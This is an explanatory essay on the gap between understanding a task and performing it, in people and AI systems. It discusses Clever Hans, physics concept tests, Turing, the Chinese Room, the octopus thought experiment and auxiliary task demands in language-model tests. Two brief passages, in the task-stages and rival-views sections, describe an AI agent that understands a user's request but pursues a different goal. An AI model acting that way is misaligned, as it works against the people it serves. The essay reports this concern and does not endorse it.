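# Understanding a Task and Being Able to Perform It: How the Two Come Apart in AI Systems

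## What it means to understand a task and what it means to be able to perform it

A person, an animal or a machine can understand a task, be able to perform it, both, or neither. An electrician who wires two switches to one hall light, and knows why swapping two of the wires would leave it dark, understands the job and can do it. A driver who follows spoken directions from a phone reaches the right house without understanding the route, and is lost if the battery dies. A piano teacher with arthritis may know which finger should play each note, and hear why a pupil keeps stumbling, but be unable to play the passage. Someone who can't read Finnish and is given a Finnish tax return neither understands the task nor can complete it.

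The distinction between understanding a task and being able to perform it matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI). Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, now write software and operate computers. People deciding how far to rely on these models mostly judge them by test results, but a system can do well on a test without understanding the task, or do badly despite understanding it.

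### Capability, performance, competence and understanding

Capability is what a system can bring about under stated conditions, including the tools and computing budget it is given. Because the conditions are part of the definition, the driver has the capability of reaching the house only with a working phone. Performance is what an observer sees the system do on a test, usually recorded as a score. Competence is the underlying general ability that the test is supposed to measure. A pupil with a fever may do badly on an arithmetic test despite being as competent as ever, and a pupil who has seen the answer sheet may do well without any competence. How far this reasoning applies to AI is disputed.

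Understanding a task means grasping what has to be done and what success depends on. Nobody can observe this grasp directly, so most accounts tie it to what a person who understands can do. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, lists the abilities that philosophers have proposed as marks of understanding. These include seeing connections, making predictions, solving problems, weighing rival explanations and answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?" For a practical task, the useful abilities are explaining, predicting, diagnosing errors, and reasoning about what would happen if circumstances changed. The electrician can explain why the second switch needs an extra wire and predict what a third would require. If only one switch controls the light, the electrician can work out where the fault is.

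Philosophers do not agree on which of these abilities is basic, or whether any is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separately discusses accounts based on manipulating representations, knowing causes, know-how and explanation. The disagreement seldom shows in everyday life, because people who have one of these abilities usually have the others. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that human understanding tends to build up smoothly from beginner to expert, whereas AI systems have "jagged" abilities. For example, systems that solve research-level mathematics problems have also made mistakes about which of two decimals is larger.

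When a law graduate passes the bar exam, examiners infer many abilities that the exam did not test, such as the ability to handle an unfamiliar case. Chen and colleagues point out that this inference rests on assumptions about human candidates, which may not hold for a machine with the same score.

### Which system, and understanding of what

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. The question "does S understand T?" has no definite answer until someone specifies both, and many arguments about AI leave out one or the other.

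They distinguish four levels at which S can be set. A base system is a general type of machine, as in "do language models understand language?" A trained system is one particular model, frozen after training. An embedded system is that model with resources it can use while it runs, such as a search engine or a person's step-by-step prompts. A distributed system treats the model and the resources as one unit, and no single part needs to have the understanding. All four have human counterparts. One can ask whether human beings understand language, whether the graduates of a certain institute understand English, whether those graduates understand formal logic when they have pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

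An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. For agents, the most important choice is whether to attribute understanding to the model alone or to the model with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and input format. If the harness keeps a map of every room the agent has entered, the agent can easily find its way back. It is fair to credit the combination with knowing the layout, but the model without the map may be unable to locate itself. The two levels are sometimes hard to separate from outside, since many products that look like a single model pass each query to one of several. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers may then have to attribute understanding to whatever level they can examine.

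We also need to specify what a system understands about a task. It can be the goal (what would count as success), the environment (how the surroundings respond to an action) or the method (why these steps bring about that result). A game-playing agent might know that it must reach the exit but not know what makes the doors open. It might also get through the doors with a sequence of moves that happens to work, without understanding why they work, and nobody watching the screen would know.

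Chen and colleagues illustrate what hangs on this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula leaves out air resistance, so on a particular test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. A scientist who takes the test score to be what understanding consists in will rank LOOK-UP higher. One who takes the score as indirect evidence can rank EQUATION higher, because it contains the dependence of distance on time, and the table has that only implicitly.

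The two scientists agree on every fact about the programs. They disagree about whether understanding is a matter of what a system has inside it (a model-based account, in the review's terms) or of what it can do (an ability-based account). In this example, an ability-based account need not favour the table. LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is missing from the table, so anyone who counts performance on new cases will also prefer EQUATION. LOOK-UP does better only if the target is set very narrowly, as the distances in this particular set of records. Inner structure alone does not determine whether a system understands, either. Chen and colleagues remark that people hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if he regularly misapplies it, even if a scan could find the law encoded in his brain.

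### The four stages of an agent's task

An agent's work on a task consists of interpreting the goal, assessing the situation, planning, and executing, which here means carrying out a plan that is already settled. For example, an agent in a company's accounts department might be told to delete the duplicate invoices for March.

If an agent asked to delete duplicate invoices treats any two invoices for the same amount as duplicates, it has misread the goal, since two deliveries of the same goods can produce two genuine invoices for the same amount. An agent that knows what a duplicate is may still misread the situation, for example by failing to notice that two invoices numbered 2041 come from different suppliers. An agent that understands both the goal and the situation can still plan badly. It may decide to delete the older copy in each pair without considering that the payment record is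 attached to that copy. Finally, an agent with a sound plan can make a mistake in carrying it out. At the fortieth invoice, it may select the row above the one it meant, or lose its place and handle the same pair twice.

In all these cases the company finds that the wrong invoices have gone, but the final state of the accounts does not show which stage failed. To find out, an engineer can check each stage separately by having the agent restate the request, describe what is on the screen, or write out its plan before it acts. The engineer can also give the agent a correct plan, and if it still fails, the fault lies at least partly in execution. Misreading the goal or the situation is a failure to understand. A bad plan usually is too, because a plan reflects the agent's beliefs about what the result depends on. But an agent can understand the whole job and still make a mistake at the fortieth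 row.

This scheme doesn't cover two cases. First, an agent may understand the request correctly but plan for a different goal, which is a failure of neither understanding nor skill. Second, an agent may succeed even though one of the early stages went wrong, a problem psychologists knew about long before there were computers. For example, if the true duplicates all happen to be at the bottom of the list, an agent that deletes whatever is at the bottom will do the job perfectly.

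### Clever Hans

At exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans tapped out the answers to sums, spelling exercises and questions about the calendar. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained in *Clever Hans* that this could be tested by asking questions whose answers the questioner did not know.

Pfungst showed the horse, Hans, numbered cards. In some trials the questioner knew the number and in others nobody present had seen it, and Pfungst alternated the two so that tiredness or an unfamiliar set-up could not explain the difference. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. When von Osten himself asked, Hans tapped fourteen times for a card marked 8 while the number was hidden from von Osten, and eight times once von Osten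 had seen it.

Pfungst tested addition in the same way. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

Pfungst then looked for the source of the answers. He fitted Hans with large blinders and found that 6% of the horse's responses were correct in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, compared with 89% in the 56 trials where he could. (In another 11, Hans strained so hard to look round that Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner.) Hans was watching for small, involuntary movements of the questioner's head. Questioners bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up by a barely visible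 amount, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could get any answer he liked by giving it on purpose.

Hans did have a capability. He gave right answers nearly every time he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and more trials of that kind would only have confirmed it. But he was remarkably good at reading human posture and had no understanding of numbers. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the ability to do sums belonged to a distributed system made up of the horse and the person in front of him. Pfungst could distinguish Hans's skill from an understanding of numbers because he kept the question the same and removed the one condition he suspected the success depended on.

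### Physics students and the Force Concept Inventory

The separation between understanding and skill seen in Hans also appears in university students, in whom the two are supposed to grow together, so the limits of horses don't fully explain it.

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test that involves almost no calculation. Each question asks the student to choose between the Newtonian answer and answers based on common-sense beliefs, such as the belief that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Hestenes and colleagues report that most physics professors at first find the questions too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by their own students' results. The average score in regular high-school classes in Arizona rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. In the regular course at Arizona State University, it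 rose from 52% to 63%. Hestenes and colleagues put the threshold for Newtonian thinking at about 80%, and even the regular course at Harvard averaged only 77%. They add that students with only moderate scores may still do well in conventional physics exams.

In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) describes giving an earlier version of the test to his own class at Harvard. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught them, "or by the way I think about these things?" Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in one midterm exam. One required students to set up and solve equations for the current in a circuit. The other required no calculation and asked what happens to the bulbs and the battery when someone closes a switch. Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the supposedly easier question, according to *Background*,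 an overview of research on physics teaching.

Individual students' scores are more informative than the averages. About half the students (52%) did roughly equally well on both questions, but 39% did much worse on the conceptual one, and a few of these got full marks on the calculation and zero on the conceptual one. Over 40% of the class believed that closing the switch left the current through the battery unchanged. Only 9% did worse on the calculation, and with a single pair of questions, some of them may just have made an algebra mistake.

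More practice does not seem to close the gap between using formulas and understanding the concepts behind them. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students used the formulas well but still had many of the common misconceptions, and there was little correlation between the number of problems they had solved and their conceptual understanding.

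Two students whom the researcher David Hammer interviewed at Berkeley, called Liza and Ellen in his study and described in *Background*, come close to the two mixed cases. A homework problem asked which of two balls lands first if one is thrown sideways and the other straight down from the same height at the same speed. Liza wrote out the equations of motion for both and got the answer with some difficulty. Ellen called the answer obvious because the second ball starts with a greater downward speed and has the same height to cover. Liza did well with formulas over the semester, though when Hammer asked where one of them came from, she pointed to the book. Ellen wanted to know why things were so, fell behind, and recovered only when she gave that up and worked as Liza did. She is an imperfect example of understanding without ability, since her intuitions often disagreed with Newton's physics.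 Hammer also treated his conclusions as tentative.

The inventory is also only a test, and researchers have studied what it measures. Hestenes and colleagues found in interviews that students fairly often pick the Newtonian answer for a non-Newtonian reason, so they advise treating any score below about 80% as an upper limit on understanding. They also concede that students can memorise the answers.

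In people, understanding a task and being able to perform it are related. In 1991 Mazur replaced much of his lecturing with short conceptual questions that students argued over in class, and gave them the final exam he had set in 1985. They did markedly better than the 1985 students, although he had spent less time on problem-solving. The two groups were different students, six years apart, but the result suggests that understanding helps with ordinary exam problems even when it isn't strictly necessary.

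### Rival views of how the two are related

There is no agreed account of how an AI system's understanding of a task relates to its ability to perform it. On the behaviourist view, as Nguyen describes it, understanding consists in what a system observably does, so a system that succeeds broadly and reliably enough understands the task. Alan Turing's test is in line with this view, and John Searle argued against it with his Chinese Room. Others regard every test score as fallible evidence of competence, because a test can overstate or understate what a system is able to do.

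On representational and functionalist views, understanding lies in how a system's internal states are organised. Some defenders of these views require a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict the effects of actions. On grounding views, those representations must also connect with the world through perception and action. Sceptics argue that much of the apparent success of AI comes from shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answers on the test cases by relying on something other than what the test was meant to measure.

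Some researchers attribute many failures to execution, in which a system has a correct plan but makes mistakes while carrying it out. Others describe a knowing-doing gap, a difference between what a system correctly states or represents about a task and what it then does. A third view is that a system understands an environment only if it can work out the rules of one it has never encountered, and that winning in the new environment doesn't prove it has worked them out. The view that most concerns people who work on AI safety is that some failures reflect neither a lack of understanding nor a lack of ability, because the system understood what the user asked for and pursued something else.

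## Whether reliable success is enough for understanding

The oldest disagreement about machine understanding is over whether success can prove it. Behaviourists hold that enough success amounts to understanding, while their opponents hold that no amount of success by a machine would be enough. Some people think that nothing beyond success is worth asking about. Both views developed long before computers could hold a conversation, which is why much of the argument is about imaginary machines.

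### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, at first a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

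Turing did not claim that thinking consists in winning the imitation game. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is too unlike human thought to win, so losing proves little. His case for taking success seriously rests on how people judge one another. Nobody can check directly that another person thinks, so people follow the polite convention that everyone does. Examiners already use a version of the game, the oral exam, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". A machine that only played a recording of a poem could not answer such questions. If the answers stayed good, Turing expected most sceptics to drop their objection, because otherwise they would have to doubt that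 other people think.

Many philosophers have nevertheless read the game as a definition. In a text for edX's philosophy course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Ned Block describes it as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. Which objections work depends heavily on whether success defines understanding or is only evidence of it.

### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities whose owner doesn't understand why they work. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This gets the chick more food, but the chick doesn't need to know that reason. Likewise, a calculating machine can add perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

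Dennett's more controversial claim is that comprehension is made up of competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that produces them, and that it comes in degrees. A cuckoo that left the eggs alone whenever food was plentiful would comprehend a little more than one that always pushed them out, and one that could teach the trick to another cuckoo would comprehend more still. If Dennett is right, there is no point at which success turns into understanding, and two systems with all the same competences can't differ in whether they understand.

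Even so, a high score on a narrow test is not a sign of much comprehension. Dennett himself warned that people would overestimate how much their machines comprehend and give them authority well beyond their competence.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Turing's forecast came true later than he predicted, but by a wide margin. In a test at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Erika Johnson reports the result in the university's article about a 2026 *Nature* commentary by four of its researchers, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another.

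The commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. The researchers think leading models meet the first two, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans. They also reject the demand for a body, pointing out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

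The commentary is about intelligence, so applying its argument to understanding requires a further step. It considers the objection that language models only recombine patterns from their training text, without understanding, and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Success on new problems refutes the prediction that they will fail, but it refutes the claim that they lack understanding only if understanding is whatever a system needs to solve new problems. The two camps disagree about whether it is. Bergen adds that researchers do not know why these systems succeed.

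Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that a model which passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law, and that saying it knows the law is a further inference. He also finds the reasoning circular. Engineers train language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so such text can't be independent evidence of thought. This second point is stronger because it gives a specific reason to trust such text less from a machine than from a person. It is weaker where something other than a reader's impression decides the result. Salvaggio accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and says that a machine behaving as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, and to the commentary's shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general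 intelligence", a term with associations of its own.

Some people avoid the question of whether a model understands, because they see no reason to worry about how it produces its outputs as long as they get the ones they want. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call them "indifferentists" and observe that more people practise this position than defend it in print. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, comes close to indifferentism in one respect, because he proposes replacing the question of whether a model has a mind with the question of which tasks it performs reliably. But he still credits current models with substantial "functional" understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, while denying them the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have.

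### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a customer is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program can infer that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this unstated.

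Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to the first batch's by shape alone. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to pass back out. Without his knowledge, they call the three batches a "script", a "story" and "questions", the rules a "program", and the symbols he returns "answers". Searle supposes that with practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those questions equally well.

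To an outside observer, Searle's Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding. The set-up resembles one in Turing's paper, which explains a digital computer as a replacement for a clerk with a rule book and unlimited paper, except that Searle imagines himself as the clerk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the target is functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, whatever material plays that role.

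The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. This inference isn't secure, because the system is now part of the man, and a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a choir can include a soprano without being one. Searle also argues that the only reason to credit a subsystem in the man with understanding is that the right symbols come out, and whether that is a good enough reason is the point in dispute. That is fair, but his own evidence that nothing understands the Chinese is that the man finds he doesn't, and defenders of the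 systems reply never claimed that he did.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that cognition isn't only symbol manipulation. He then reruns the thought experiment with some of the Chinese symbols coming from the camera and some of those he hands out driving the motors. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. People who hold that understanding needs a connection with the world can answer that the robot has that connection and that it doesn't matter whether the man knows about it, so this exchange also depends on the systems reply.

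Critics also told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, as Dennett later argued. Searle agreed, and gave his own French and German as examples of partial understanding, but he said that a computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing.

Searle denied only that anything understands solely because it runs a program, which is a narrower claim than the one he is known for. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that whether something with a different chemistry could think is an empirical question.

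### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the sceptical case to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

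O handles small talk about the sunset well. When A describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, O may avoid detection by telling her it's a great idea. But O couldn't build one, because it has no way of knowing what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. According to Bender and Koller, A supplies the meaning of such replies herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't give a useful answer, and the bear eats A before she notices that she isn't talking to B.

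Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which generally concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system that has seen only the expressions has no way to learn what speakers intend by them.

Some replies dispute the definition. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do language models' words refer?* (2024), start from a well-known theory of reference. On this theory, a person who knows almost nothing about a dead mathematician can still refer to him by name, because the name was passed down through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. The messages on the cable also come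 from speakers connected with coconuts, so O's words might refer to coconuts for the same reason.

The other reply is that the bear story contained a prediction, and language models have since passed that kind of test. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, most of what it wrote was useless. Current models readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller's defenders can say that these models have read thousands of accounts of bear attacks, whereas O had only two islanders' chat. That explains the difference, but defenders who say this also concede that enough text can do what the story suggested it could not. The conclusion about meaning still holds only because it follows from the definition. It also no longer applies to many of the systems in use, because developers increasingly train models on data other than text, as Lin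 notes.

### A table of every conversation

Turing expected follow-up questions to expose recorded answers. Ned Block, in effect, imagined a recording with an answer to every possible follow-up. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically however they were questioned, yet differ in intelligence because of how they work inside.

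The machine that supports this view takes part in a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers writes out every one in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular aunt would say. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the line after them. It only repeats this lookup until the hour is up. The judge gets an intelligent reply every time, but Block credits the intelligence to the programmers, not the machine.

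The size of the table is easy to work out. If the judge can make any of *b* remarks at each turn, and the programmers store one reply to each, then a conversation of *n* turns needs

rows = bⁿ

Even if a judge could type only 1,000 different things on each turn, which is unrealistically few, a table covering ten turns would need 10³⁰ rows. Covering 27 turns would take 10⁸¹ rows, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A more realistic figure for *b* is the number of 100-character strings made from 26 letters and a space, which is 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³. With that figure, the first turn alone would need more rows than there are atoms.

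A machine that calculates its answers avoids this growth. Turing worked out that 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, can be filled in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ different ways. A clerk can write whichever arrangement is needed on those 100 sheets, while a table would need a separate row for each one.

Although nobody could build the table, it counts against the claim that understanding *is* the capacity to give sensible replies to anything, because a single conceivable case of the capacity without the understanding refutes that claim. Dennett's supporters can dispute the example by saying that people have no reliable intuitions about a machine larger than the universe. One can also object that the replies belong to the programmers and the table only passes them on. If so, the example shows that the machine isn't the one answering, and it shows less about inner processing than Block wanted.

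The table is a much weaker objection to the claim that success is *evidence* of understanding. Such a table is impossible, so anything that converses sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, consists of about eight billion stored numbers. Even if each turn had only 1,000 possible remarks, there would be 10¹² four-turn conversations, too many for the model to store one number for each. Lin makes the same point by observing that most of what a model writes recombines patterns from many sources and is not a copy. That rules out a complete table, but a model might still have stored particular answers or rely on shortcuts.

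The same calculation is much less reassuring for a fixed test. A test with 1,000 published questions needs a table of only 1,000 rows, and a cheap memory card could hold several thousand such tables. How strongly success indicates understanding therefore depends heavily on how many different situations the system might have faced.

### Deciding when to trust an output

Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who has to decide when to rely on a machine can't avoid the question of understanding. They call this the reintroduction argument, and they direct it at the indifferentists and at "deflationists", who want to describe language models only in mathematical or statistical terms.

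Their example is a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient, receives an unexpected diagnosis, and needs to know how far to trust it. A mathematical description of the model won't help her, because the model turns input text into probabilities for the next piece of text whether the diagnosis is brilliant or ridiculous. If she calls this process pattern-matching, she still has to distinguish patterns that reflect how the disease works from those that reflect only how people write about it.

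The doctor might turn to the model's record instead. Suppose it scored 95% on a set of diagnostic cases, 5% of which were atypical. One model could get that score by diagnosing every typical case correctly and every atypical case incorrectly, while another could get it by being right about 95% of each kind. The score alone therefore doesn't tell her whether to trust the model with an unusual patient. She could look only at past cases like this one, but Queloz and Beckmann reply that which cases are alike depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she is asking the model.

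So the doctor has to ask about something that persists inside the model from one case to the next. She might ask whether its answer would change if the cause of the disease were different, whether it handles new variations, whether its answers to related questions fit together, or whether it has learned a general rule behind the cases. Philosophers have proposed each of these as an account of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who draws the distinction the doctor needs is using the concept of understanding, or a recognisable descendant of it, under another name. They then define understanding for AI by the mechanisms inside a model.

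The argument works against the claim that a score is all anyone needs, but it applies to fewer decisions than Queloz and Beckmann suggest. Someone who can check an answer before acting on it doesn't have to trust the system that produced it. A mathematician can run a proof through a proof-checking program, and a doctor can sometimes order a blood test to confirm or rule out a diagnosis. Other decisions depend on how often a model is right across many ordinary cases rather than on whether it is right in one unusual case. A hospital that uses a model to sort 100,000 routine scans a year may need only the error rate on a random sample of those scans, which it can measure without knowing how the model works internally.

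Track records can also be more informative than a single percentage. Scoring atypical cases separately would distinguish the two models that have the same 95% overall. A doctor can often tell that a set of symptoms is rare without knowing its cause, and so can tell which score applies. This won't work for a patient unlike any on record, so the argument still holds in that case.

Lin describes two trials that complicate the picture of the doctor. In the first, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In the second, which used the same cases, clinicians and the model made separate assessments, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. The clinicians' accuracy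 was 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Access to the model was evidently not enough for doctors to use it well. Changing the procedure helped, and the doctors didn't need to work out what the model understood. But researchers had to test the procedure to learn that it works, and they tested it on written cases with known answers.

The concept that the reintroduction argument brings back may not be the concept of understanding. A mercury thermometer responds to the temperature itself, works in rooms it has never been in, and would have given a different reading if the room had been colder. It has at least two of the features the doctor was looking for, and people rightly trust it, but nobody thinks it understands heat. Searle made the same point about automatic doors that "know" when to open. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a thermometer answers only one question, while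 the doctor needs a system whose answers to many questions about causes and treatments fit together. The doctor's concept would then demand more than a thermometer can do, and would be closer to Lin's functional understanding. Searle could accept all of this and still deny that the model understands anything in his sense. The reintroduction argument shows that people need some such distinction, but leaves open which machines, if any, count as understanding.

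### What evidence could change anyone's mind

Nguyen thinks that debates over whether current systems understand often stem less from disagreement about facts than from different philosophical assumptions about what understanding requires. This is most true of the extreme positions. Someone who defines understanding as successful behaviour could change their mind about a system if it started to fail, but not because of anything found inside it while it still succeeded. Searle said it would be irresistible to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, but that he would stop doing so if he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. So no test result could persuade him that a system known to run on a program understands. Evidence that its hardware has the same causal powers as a brain could persuade him, but he gave no test for those powers.

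If a system trained only on text gave good advice about the bear, Bender and Koller ought to change their view of what such a system can do, but not their view of what meaning is. Training on images or on the results of actions would matter more to them, because it would give the words something outside language to refer to. Piantadosi and Hill would look at how a model's internal states relate to one another, and would think less of a model if the relations among its concepts were jumbled.

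Experiments are most informative for people who treat success as evidence of understanding. Turing's examiner should become less confident that a machine understands if it answers well only until the follow-up questions reach unfamiliar material. Someone who shares Block's view should become more confident on finding that a model works out its answers, and less confident on finding that it retrieves stored ones. Investigators following Dennett's approach would ask which related competences a system has and how far each extends, and they can test several of these without examining the system's internals.

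An indifferentist cares only about outputs, so they need a different kind of evidence. They should be persuaded by two systems with the same record, one of which fails badly in use, and a test of understanding that would have identified that system beforehand. If such tests never predicted failures better than ordinary scores, indifference would be sensible.

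## Why a score can overstate or understate what a system understands

Researchers who treat success merely as evidence of understanding think careful tests can measure understanding, but a single score is a poor measure of it. A system may score well without understanding the task, as the horse Clever Hans did. It may also understand the task but score badly because the test requires something else it can't do. Sceptics about AI have written a great deal about misleadingly high scores but much less about misleadingly low ones.

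### From Chomsky's grammar to fair comparisons

The argument began in linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. He took linguistic theory to be mainly about an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and never forgets, loses concentration or slips. What real people say depends on their memory and attention as well as their competence. Few English speakers can follow "the rat that the cat that the dog chased caught ate the cheese" at first hearing, but they can work it out with pencil and paper because it uses only rules they know.

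Psychologists who study infants and animals distinguish between understanding a task and performing it because their subjects can't say what they understand. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what will happen. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To find out, researchers showed infants scenes of objects resting on a surface or floating in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should take the same care when they test machines.

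Programs that recognise images sometimes make mistakes that look absurd. One labelled a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants' choices matched the program's more often than chance would predict.

In another case, Ullman and colleagues showed people and programs small pieces of photographs. People's accuracy dropped sharply once the pieces shrank below a critical size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that the two recognise objects in different ways. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing a program, the program's accuracy dropped sharply too. These results remove two reasons for thinking that the programs see differently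 from people, though they don't show that the programs see as people do.

### Extra demands in tests of language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for auxiliary task demands in tests of language models. These are difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, for example, turning a sum into a story adds the demand of reading the story, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

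To test whether a language model can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied", researchers can ask it which sentence is better and have it reply 1 or 2. Because a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, they can also compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, which doesn't require it to interpret a question about grammar. Hu and Frank used both methods for grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage. For reasoning problems, they compared the answers a model wrote with the probabilities it gave to answers on a list. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer.

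They tested 13 openly available models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All were base models, which have had no further training in following instructions. Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would hurt weaker models more. For tests with right and wrong answers, they measured this as a "demand gap":

gap = log odds of success on the low-demand test − log odds of success on the high-demand test

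The log odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a model that scores 80% on the low-demand test and 50% on the high-demand test has a log-odds gap of about 1.39.

The gap generally shrank as models grew. This trend was clear for digit analogies (p = 0.009) and word prediction (p = 0.005), and only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for problems like the chair and coat, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Models in the Pythia family, which were trained on far less text, often didn't fit the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model from different points in its training. On digit analogies and word prediction, the low-demand method revealed ability earlier in training.

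Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that guesses will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it. A weak model would therefore do better at choosing than at writing even if it had no hidden ability. The grammar and word-prediction comparisons avoid this problem, but the grammar effect was small, and word prediction is what the models learned to do in training. Choosing is also not always easier than writing. West and colleagues found that models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the wrong options were deliberately hard to rule out.

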